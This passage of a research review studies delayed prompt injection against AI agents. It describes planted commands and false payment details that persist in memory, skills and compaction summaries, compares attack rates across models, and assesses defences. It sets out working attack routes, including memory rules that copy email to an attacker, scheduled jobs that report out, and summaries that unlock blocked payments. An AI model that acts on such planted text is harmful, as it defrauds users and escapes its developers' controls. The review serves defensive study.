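The supplier in the opening example could use this by stating false payment details in the proposal as data, without any command. A later request for an invoice could then lead the assistant to retrieve those details. Training the model to ignore planted commands would not help.

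Whether a command succeeds depends heavily on how its trigger is worded. In the main tests, the command waited for the agent to use a particular tool. Li and colleagues also tried triggers in the wording of the user's message, such as a deadline, a mood or a place, with 50 cases of each kind. Success rose from 12% with the tool trigger to 72–88% with the others on Qwen3.5-Plus, and from 12% to 64–82% on Qwen3.5-Flash. A low rate with one trigger may therefore mean that the trigger did not make the model recall the command. Li and colleagues did not repeat this test on GPT-5.4, so its success rate of zero may not hold for other triggers.

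Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of planted text. Among four Qwen3 models, the success rate of commands in the conversation history rose from 27.2% with 4 billion parameters to 52.5% with 32 billion, while the rate for false facts fell from 88.0% to 75.3%. If better recall of earlier text were the only difference in the larger models, both rates should have risen.

### The effect of twenty interactions

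Li and colleagues also tested false facts over longer distances, by inserting unrelated requests between planting and trigger. They ran this test only on Qwen3.5-Plus, with 143 to 150 usable cases for each of these figures:

| Where the false fact was | Success at distance 1 | Success at distance 20 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | 62.7% | 40.7% | 65% |
| Memory | 49.3% | 42.7% | 87% |
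| Skills | 68.5% | 63.1% | 92% |

The drop for the conversation history is much too large to be chance, but the small drops for memory and skills could be. The theoretical argument implies this pattern if recall limits the attack. If only recall changed, the model's chance of using the planted fact from its history fell by about a third over 20 interactions.

That interpretation is incomplete because Li and colleagues did not check whether the model could still state the planted fact. The added requests may have made the model more cautious or given it other details to use instead. The user's request also pointed to a saved detail, so the test is closer to cued recall than to the unprompted recall that a delayed command depends on. Commands could lose their effect faster with distance, but the study did not test them over 20 interactions.

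### Memory and skills bring old text back

The agents in this benchmark had instructions to review everything in their memory at the start of each request and to read the relevant skill before using a tool. An agent therefore rereads the planted text just before acting, no matter how long ago it saved that text. The model needs to recall the text only over a short distance, much as in the two-turn experiment.

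Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, classify delayed attacks by where the planted text waits and by how far the effect is from the original source. The effect can come in a later session, through a different communication channel, through messages to the owner's contacts, or in a program outside the agent. They list five places where planted text can wait, and these differ in how much the model has to remember:

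| Where the text waits | What brings it back | Long-context recall needed at the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nothing, since it is still there | Yes |
| Long-term memory | The agent searches or loads its memory | Little |
| Skill | The agent opens the skill for a related task | Little |
| File | The agent or another program reads the file | Little or none |
| Scheduled job | A timer starts the job | None |

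One of Maloyan and Namiot's scenarios shows how an attack can move between these places. An attacker emails a useful-sounding tip about a daily system check, containing a web address, and the agent saves a summary to memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the check from that email. The agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address, and from then on the job runs without the model. Maloyan and Namiot traced this route through the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on its owner's computer, but did not measure how often it would succeed.

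Models can also treat the same command differently depending on where it comes back from. These are Li and colleagues' success rates for delayed commands, in percent:

| Model | Conversation history | Memory | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.3 | 25.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 57.4 |
| Mean of all seven models | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |

GPT-5.4 resisted every command in its conversation history but carried out about a third of those in its memory and skills, possibly because it treats them as its own notes. This explanation would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that probes identify the source of remembered text less reliably than the source of tool outputs.

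Storage gives an attack more chances to fail, because the agent first has to save the planted text. Attacks that planted false facts in memory rarely worked on the smaller Qwen3 models, with a success rate of 1.3% for the 4B model compared with 18.7% for the 32B model. Li and colleagues think the small models may be bad at using memory. For attacks planted in skills, success rose from 1.3% to 53.7%. A more capable model can thus be more exposed because it uses its storage tools better.

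Saved text also gives the attacker more than one chance. When Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a command to memory but not followed it, Li and colleagues sent another trigger in a new session. Counting both attempts, the success rate among commands saved to memory rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For commands in skills, it barely changed, from 27.2% to 28.6%. A developer who tests each planted instruction only once could seriously underestimate the risk from memory.

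Delayed attacks also work with real tools. In OpenCode, a coding agent with working file, database and web tools, about 40% of 150 delayed attacks succeeded on both Qwen3.5-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. On the simulated benchmark, the best of three defences checked both incoming content and proposed changes to memory and skills. It cut the average attack success rate on four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

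### Storing an instruction and acting on it

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured storage and action separately. Each run had four sessions, and the software erased the conversation after each one. In the first, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a document collection and save them. The collection contained a false rule that outgoing emails should also go to an outside address. Two sessions of unrelated work followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

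Of 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, seven sent an email to the attacker's address in at least 9 out of 10 runs, and eleven more did so less often. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both stored the address every time, but GPT-5 sent the email in 1 run out of 10 and GPT-5.1 in all 10. Storing the planted text is therefore a poor predictor of acting on it.

Three other models never sent the email in 40 runs each, which looked like resistance. But the user had asked only for a draft and supplied nothing to put in it, and these models sent almost no emails to anyone. Leong therefore ran a follow-up in which the user provided the content and asked the agent to send the email:

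| Model | Runs with an email to the attacker, draft only | Runs with an email to the attacker, draft and send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

Whether the agent sent the email also varied with what it had written in its notes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku sent the email in 11 of the 17 runs in which they had stored the rule as a plain instruction. They never sent it in the other 23 runs, in which they had stored the rule with a warning or a request to verify it, or had not stored the address. Leong did not assign the wording at random, so a model that was already suspicious may have both written the warning and held back later. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that models are less likely to adopt an instruction when they recall where it came from.

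This study also comes closest to testing the effect of removing recall. Leong removed the tool that retrieves the contents of saved notes, and the attack success rate fell from almost 100% to zero on the seven open models with stable results.

When Leong removed the retrieval tool only in the last session, GPT-5.1 still sent the email in 74 of 99 runs, each time after searching the document collection again and finding the original rule. With both the retrieval and document search tools removed, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini never sent it in 905 runs. When the retrieval tool was present but returned nothing, neither model searched the documents, and the attack failed in all 295 runs.

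A programming error in an earlier version of the study provided a similar test. The memory tool discarded the text of the rule and kept only a label. After Leong fixed the error, GPT-5.1 sent the email in all 10 runs. When he reintroduced the error the same day, it sent the email in none of the runs.

These experiments show that the attack needs some route back to the planted text. They don't show what a modest improvement in recall would do, because each change either blocks a route or leaves it fully open. The agent was also very likely to find the malicious documents, because the last session's request to review stored policies was a strong cue and two of the three documents in the collection were malicious.

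Better recall doesn't have to make a model follow delayed instructions. Leong added a system prompt that told the agent not to act on email rules from memory, and left the retrieval tool in place. Without the prompt, each model sent the email in all 50 runs. With it, GPT-5.1 sent the email in 0 of 50 runs, while GPT-4.1-mini still sent it in all 50.

### What survives compaction

Compaction, which replaces older context with a summary, can remove planted text or move it closer to the trigger. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and other coding agents mostly use some form of it. If the summary leaves out the planted text, *K* is zero, unless the agent can read the source again. If the summary includes it, a passage from 200,000 tokens back moves close to the end of the context.

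A request for a summary is a cue for the model to recall planted text. Codex's compaction prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, lists constraints, user preferences, next steps and any critical data as things to include. An attacker's instruction that looks like a constraint or an unfinished task fits that list, and a false account number looks like critical data. A model with better long-context recall will probably produce a more complete summary, including more of the planted text. But *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) documents that summaries can omit things the user asked for, so an attacker's instruction may survive even when the user's restriction is lost.

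Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied what happens to planted text during compaction. They looked at Progent, a defence that reads the user's request, works out which actions it permits, and blocks everything else. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message, so a defence that looks for the request in the latest user message reads the summary instead.

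In the paper's example, the user of a banking agent asks about spending in March. One transaction contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. When the context is compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent then permits it. In the main runs, which used a small summarising model, the attacks that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded after it about as often as with no defence.

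Progent normally derives its permissions once per session. Fei and colleagues had it derive them again for each new request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks without this change and 68% with it. The weakness they found therefore depends on this change.

They split the survival of planted text into two factors. If *s* is the share of summaries that keep the attacker's account number, and *c* is the share of those after which the permissions name that account, then the overall share is

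*s* × *c*

If compaction leaves the account number out of the summary, the software can name it in the permissions only by guessing. For permissions of up to ℓ characters and an account number with *h* bits of randomness, the chance of a correct guess is at most ℓ²/2^*h*. With 2,000 characters and 16 random digits, that is about 4 in 10 billion. Even without the number, the user can still be exposed if the resulting permissions allow payments to anyone.

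The strongest summarising models tested flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged planted data. In one test, the user told the agent which account to pay the rent into, a notice from the attacker then gave a different account as plain data, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. The permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. The two percentages include cases in which the permissions allowed any recipient, so they don't measure how often the attacker's account number survived summarisation.

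Fei and colleagues also prove a limit on any system that judges only by the text:

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *D*

The left-hand side is the rate at which the system accepts genuine records minus the rate at which it accepts forged ones. *D* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 when they are statistically identical and 1 when a perfect reader could always tell them apart. If *D* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. A model can learn to flag a planted command because it looks different from ordinary data, but a well-made false fact looks like ordinary data, so neither better recall nor a better summary can reveal it from the text alone.

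Their solution gives the agent the summary but derives permissions only from the user's original messages, which the software authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged. None of 40 attacks succeeded against it.

Summaries can also introduce false permissions without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open models tasks with an exact record of which actions were allowed. Two AI reviewers confirmed a false permission in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. When Chu replaced the sentences containing false permissions with neutral text and reran the agent from the same point, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs. In a smaller set, they fell only from 17 to 11 out of 48.

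As a check, Chu also planted a false approval in summaries. Agents then took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs, but in only one after he replaced that sentence. A single sentence in a summary can be enough to make an agent take a forbidden action, at least with small models.

### Searchable older context in Codex

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*) and introduced an alternative to compaction with it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes in Codex as it moves from one context window to the next, instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. It can also search earlier windows, including messages and tool outputs, for details it left out of its notes. A user's description in *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex* adds that the software limits the size of the active context and can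 start a new window from the saved notes and history. The feature was experimental and off by default at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

Codex also has an optional memory that can carry preferences, recurring workflows and project conventions from one conversation to another, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. On the same page, OpenAI advises teams to keep mandatory rules in project documents rather than rely on memory alone.

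With ordinary compaction, planted text that the summary omits is usually gone. In Codex with Astra, it remains searchable in an earlier window, so *K* stays high even if the text appears in neither the notes nor the current context. Its effect then depends on whether the model searches the history and what it searches for. If the user asks for an invoice, a search for earlier mentions of invoices could bring back the supplier's line just when it applies.

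The same search could also help the user because it returns the original text. A summary may have turned a supplier's instruction into an unfinished task with no sign of who wrote it. If the search results show that the line came from a supplier's proposal, the model has a better chance of treating it as information. But in Leong's runs with GPT-5.1, the model found the false rule again in its original document and still followed it.

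## Does better recall also preserve the developer's rules and the model's refusals?

The developer's rule to confirm any change of payment details with the user also comes early in the context. A model with better recall is more likely to retrieve both that rule and the supplier's line, so it might resist more attacks.

Recall could protect the user in three ways. The model could recall the developer's rule, which lowers *E*, the chance that it carries out the command. It could recall that the line came from a supplier's proposal, which lowers *A*, the chance that it adopts the line as a command. If it decided to ignore the line on first reading, it could also recall that decision. A model can recall one of these without recalling the others.

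### How well models keep to early rules

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) used the term "instruction drift" for the gradual loss of early rules. In its tests, two language models talked to each other, each with its own system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In one example, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k followed its prompt when first asked a question, but failed to when asked the same question after a long conversation. Llama 2 70B also drifted significantly, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that the 2024 study found drift within as few as eight rounds. The 2024 researchers suspected that attention to the system prompt fades as the conversation grows, so they tried to fix the drift by amplifying that attention.

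Newer models often do better. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to its rules for four turns despite conflicting requests about style. Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its word limit on turns 2 and 3, then complied on turn 4 after a reminder. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* tested seven models from 2026 at depths of 3 to 12 turns, counting a reply only if it kept the rule and answered the current request. The average score barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, but the models differed widely. DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 100%, GPT-5.4 94.4% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 62.4%. In a 50-turn test of the six models other than Gemini, compliance was still 90.3%.

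Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found much larger declines for some rules. An agent debugging a web application read a policy file on turn 2 with eight formatting rules, such as a ban on bullet points and a requirement to include an incident number. Somewhere between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report. These are the shares of reports that complied, in percent:

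| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 16 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Incident number, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 33 | 20 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 60 | 63 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. That would weaken security, since most security rules are prohibitions. But the other rules don't fit this pattern as well. At turn 25, Mistral still followed two prohibitions, avoiding the word "however" in every report and the first person in 97%, while Qwen left out a required closing marker more than half the time at every depth.

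Imitation could explain part of the table. A model that has put the incident number in every reply has recent examples to copy, and so does a model that has slipped into bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out.

Length alone doesn't explain the failures either. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud tools made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break the rules more often. Neutral descriptions of similar length produced 38% of that increase on Gemini and none of it on Llama.

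### Does forgetting cause the failures?

A model can break a rule because it has forgotten it, or because it remembers the rule and fails to apply it. After each failure in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model to state the rule, which it could do in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion was similar for the other models (27 of 32).

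But the question was a cue, so these models may still have failed to recall the rule without one. When the researchers restated the rule in the conversation, Gemini recovered fully in 53% of its failures and the other models in 67 to 100% of theirs. Those recoveries suggest that the models had not recalled the rule when they needed it. Better recall would not fix the failures with numerical limits. At 50 turns, the models could always state such a limit but kept to it only 79% of the time, and every failure involved counting something in their own reply.

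The clearest evidence that distance matters comes from Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. After other harmless exchanges, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of the history and whether the user restated the rule. These are the shares of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the rule, in percent:

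| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 |

The first three models broke the rule frequently only when the history was long and the user did not restate the rule. They could evidently follow the rule in a long context but often failed to recall it without a reminder. Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, because it often broke even a rule it had just read.

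The long histories had 56 to 160 turns but only about 6,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 can handle far longer inputs, so doing better on needle tests would probably not have prevented these failures. A model would need to be better at recalling rules without being prompted.

Specific reminders helped much more than a general one. On Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder lowered violations in long histories from 31.1% to 28.0%, while a keyword search that brought back three earlier passages lowered them to 16.5%. Violations fell to 4.3% when Shen and colleagues had a language model record each rule with the tasks it applied to and insert the relevant rules when a task resumed.

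### When an attacker is present

None of those tests involved an attack. In jailbreak tests on Qwen3.5-4B, *Constitutional adapters* found that a system prompt's protection declined when up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses came between the prompt and the attack.

Forgetting the system prompt can explain why its benefit disappeared, but not why the model ended up resisting less often than it did with no prompt. Without a system prompt, the model resisted 44.8% of the time with no filler, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens of filler and 35.9% with 65,536. It had no rule to forget in those tests, so long inputs can also weaken the model's trained behaviour, as they did with Meta-SecAlign on whole papers.

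Protection usually works better when it is placed closer to the point where the model acts. Chen and colleagues tested their single example of a refusal against Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 77.0% of the time without the example, 71.5% with it at the start, 55.8% with it in the middle, and never with it at the end. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that a system prompt protected best against many-shot attacks when it came after the user's text. But the model then tended to repeat the prompt in its answer, which could reveal confidential instructions.

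*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that already uses this approach. It inserts a short reminder just before a decision it would otherwise get wrong, such as stopping work too early. The agent complied more often when the reminder appeared as a user message than as a system message, so a rule's message role can matter as well as its position.

Repetition has limits as a defence against prompt injection. In *LongPIBench*, a reminder of the user's task after the paper barely lowered the attack success rate, even though the model had just read the reminder. Repeating an outdated rule can also do harm. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, models reminded of a rule the user had since changed followed the old version in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero.

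### Refusals in long agent tasks

Models also refuse harmful requests because of their training, without any rule in the context. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested whether these refusals hold up in long contexts. They gave agents harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. In the main tests, the padding was random tokens placed after the task. The four models reacted very differently:

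- GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens.
- Grok 4 Fast started at about 80%. The paper's abstract puts its rate at 200,000 tokens at about 10%, but the results section says it fell only by half.
- GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length up to 150,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as it approached its limit of 128,000.

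GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals did not necessarily reflect better judgement. Its score on harmless tasks also dropped, from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok refused less, but this did not make it more dangerous at the longest length, because its score on harmless tasks fell to zero. When the padding comes after the task, a model that loses track of the task neither refuses it nor carries it out.

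Sometimes the agent refused only after making at least one tool call. For example, an agent might look up sensitive information and refuse only when it has to post the result. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Counting refusals makes such a run look safe even if its first steps have already done damage.

These results are little help in predicting whether an agent would follow the supplier's line, because its training gives it no reason to refuse an ordinary change of payment details. To refuse, it needs a rule or some memory of where the line came from.

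### Remembering an earlier refusal or a source

A model that rejects planted text once may encounter it again at the next trigger. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often agents that had refused a harmful request later carried it out under continued pressure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B gave in after at most 10% of their refusals, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Llama-3.3-70B is much older than Haiku 4.5, so a newer model isn't necessarily more likely to keep refusing.

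The pressure makes it hard to tell whether the agents forgot their refusals or remembered them and gave in. For delayed instructions, the closest result comes from Li and colleagues' test of commands saved to memory. Not following a command once gave little protection against a second trigger, although the model may never have decided to reject the command. A written warning may last longer. In Leong's follow-up runs, no agent emailed the attacker after storing the false rule with a warning or a request to verify it.

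Long-context recall can't preserve a rule that compaction has removed from the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes agents that reliably refused an action while a policy was in their context, then performed it after a summary left the policy out. An attacker can also plant text designed to make the summary omit a rule.

A model can also easily lose track of a passage's source, particularly once planted text has become part of a conversation history it treats as trusted. Developers can attach the source to the text so that the model doesn't have to recall it separately. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a defence that marks the beginning and end of each tool output with its type, such as file content, and adds a warning. Another defence repeats after every output that the agent should follow only its original instruction.

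Labels in the text still work only if the model follows them. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building the source into the model's architecture, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the content. Maloyan and Namiot propose that the surrounding software keep the labels instead. In their design, which they have not yet measured, a compaction summary inherits the source labels of everything it summarises. A supplier's line would then stay labelled as untrusted even after a model rewrote it as an unfinished task.

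### Which side gains more

Suppose a model recalls the supplier's line and the developer's rule with the same probability *q*, independently of each other. It adopts a recalled line with probability *a*, and a recalled rule stops the action with probability *b*. Then

success = *q* × *a* × (1 − *bq*)

With *a* = 0.5, better recall has opposite effects depending on how well the model applies the rule:

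| Recall of both (*q*) | Success if a recalled rule stops 30% of actions | Success if it stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.6 | 24.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.9 | 32.9% | 8.6% |

The attack's success rate rises with *q* until *bq* reaches one half, and then falls. If a recalled rule stops fewer than half of the actions, better recall always helps the attacker. The value of *b* can vary widely between models. Leong's rule against acting on remembered email instructions always stopped GPT-5.1 and never stopped GPT-4.1-mini, so better recall of the rule would protect users of GPT-5.1 but not of GPT-4.1-mini.

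In practice, a model won't recall the developer's rule and the supplier's line equally well. The rule is further back, so better recall at long distances can help it more. But the supplier's line has the advantage of sharing words with the user's request, which a general rule against following instructions in documents does not. A rule about payment details is at least on a related subject, and specific rules also did better in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

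The developer can repeat the rule before every action, while the supplier usually can't control what the model reads just before it acts. Repetition protects users most when the model's long-context recall is poor. Once the rule is always nearby, better recall mainly helps the model recall the supplier's line, although the attack still succeeds less often than it would without the repetition.

The rule also has to work every time, whereas the attacker may need only one success. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation is at least ε at each opportunity, the chance of at least one in *n* opportunities is at least

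1 − (1 − ε)^*n*

If every resumed task carried GPT-5.5's 12.4% risk, the chance of at least one violation in five tasks would be 48%.

The content of the rule matters as much as how well the model recalls it. If the supplier plants a false account number instead of a command, a rule against following instructions in documents does not apply, so recalling it perfectly would not help. A rule to confirm any change of payment details would protect the user in this case.

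## Comparisons between models: do better recall scores go with higher attack rates?

In published scores, attack rates mostly fell between recent versions of the leading models, whether recall went up or down. If better recall mainly helped attackers, newer models with better recall should have followed planted instructions more often.

The ideal study would measure recall and the success rate of prompt injection on the same models under the same conditions. Laboratories publish both kinds of score, but from separate tests and often for different models, so the comparisons below combine several sources and are only rough.

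### Recall and attack rates from one version to the next

The most useful recall scores come from the eight-needle version of MRCR, in which a model has to reproduce one of eight answers to the same request, such as the fourth. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76.0% with a million tokens of input and GPT-5.4 at 36.6% with 512,000 to a million. CodingFleet, a company that sells access to AI models, gives 74.0% for GPT-5.5 and 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI reports 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

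Many of the attack rates come from Gray Swan, a security company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition on the company's platform in which people attacked 13 models. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from attacks of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report results on this benchmark, usually as the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

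| Models | Recall near 1 million tokens | Attack success | Injection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% → 96.3% | 27.0% → 8.5% | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% → 73.8% | 20.8% → 20.0% | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 36.6% → 74.0% | 12.6% and 20.8%, not comparable | *INFUSE* for GPT-5.4, Gray Swan for GPT-5.5 |
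| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | 76.0% → 32.2% | Lower, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's own tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4% → 26.3% | 45% → 16% | Replay of 2,679 competition attacks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% and 16.4% | 1.0% and 8.5% | Competition, per attempt |

GPT-6 Astra has much better recall than GPT-5.6 Sol, and attacks on it succeed less than a third as often. Gemini 3 Pro also improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro in both measures, although the attack comparison slightly favors Gemini 3 Pro. The replayed attacks include up to nine per scenario that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or at most 369 across the 41 scenarios, and none that attackers had developed on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the remaining attacks would have succeeded on it about 36% of the time, still more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

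Only the two Claude Opus versions changed as the simple theory predicts. Recall fell, and Anthropic's release page describes Opus 4.7 as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 4.6. But it is unclear how much recall fell, because the two scores come from different sources. Opus 4.6's 76.0% comes from Anthropic's own test at maximum reasoning, while CodingFleet took Opus 4.7's 32.2% from a comparison that OpenAI published. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three scores for GPT-5.2 on inputs of about 256,000 tokens, ranging from 63.9% to 77.0% because the testers used different settings and methods of averaging. A similar 13.1-point difference would explain less than a third of the 43.8-point drop for Opus 4.7.

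According to CodingFleet, Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.7 declining to answer when information is missing, whereas the older model would have made something up. But the requested text is always present in MRCR, so a model that reports it missing has either failed to find it or isn't sure it has found it.

Recall doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so they would be a good pair to compare if the same injection test covered both. But *INFUSE* tested only GPT-5.4, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection only through known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services.

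The last row compares two models with similar recall near a million tokens. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded more than eight times as often as attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini probably had better recall at shorter lengths, since it scored 58.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, while Sonnet scored 10.8% at 256,000. Taken alone, this pair could support the idea that better recall increases exposure, but the models come from different developers, and in the competition only Gemini could reason before acting.

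### What else changed between versions

OpenAI changed more than recall between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. It trained Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that continually searches for prompt injections that work. It also changed the pretraining data and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning.

A rough calculation shows how much these changes may have mattered. On OpenAI's internal tests with planted instructions in outside content, attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold drop. Suppose the MRCR scores equaled *R*, the chance that a model recalls planted text unprompted. *R* would then have risen from 0.738 to 0.963, which on its own would make attacks 1.3 times as successful. For attack success to fall 18-fold anyway, *A* × *E* (the chance that the model adopts the recalled text as a command and carries it out) would have had to fall about 23-fold.

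The 23-fold figure is probably too high as a general measure of security, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it. The drop on Gray Swan's benchmark was smaller. Still, changes this large could easily hide the effect of a recall improvement that could raise attack success by at most 30%.

A developer's later model can also be less secure than an earlier one. Attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 5.9% of the time in a browser test, according to VentureBeat. The later Opus 5 card lists a rate of 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 in what appears to be the same test.

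### Different tests rank the same models differently

The Opus 5 card reports several injection tests for each Claude model. These are the attack success rates without added safeguards and with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
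| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 3.70% |

Mythos 5 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, but its attack success rate in the browser was over 30 times higher than Sonnet 5's. Plotting recall against attack success could therefore give opposite results for these two models, depending on the test.

The three GPT-5.6 models also rank differently on different tests. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Sol, 30.4% on Terra and 43.9% on Luna. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna had the lowest rate and Sol the highest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

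Several features of the tests can produce such differences:

- **The type of task.** Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, VentureBeat reports. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.
- **The choice of attacks.** Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the public competition, which counted every failed idea. On a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the later benchmark rose from 20.0% to 27.0% when the set of attacks grew from 1,130 to 1,810.
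- **Safeguards.** In Anthropic's browser test, its strongest safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic ran the Claude models without such safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some. OpenAI ran Astra with safeguards on, so some of its improvement may come from software outside the model.
- **Reasoning.** With reasoning switched on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

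The success rate for one attempt can't easily be converted into a rate for 15. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the benchmark result was 20.0%. The successes are probably concentrated in certain scenarios where repeated attempts often succeed, while nearly all attempts fail in the rest.

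Newer models can also have an advantage. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker learns on an earlier set of models before it attacks the latest ones, so a new model faces attacks that worked on its predecessors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, is at a disadvantage on the shared benchmark because competitors used it to develop the attacks.

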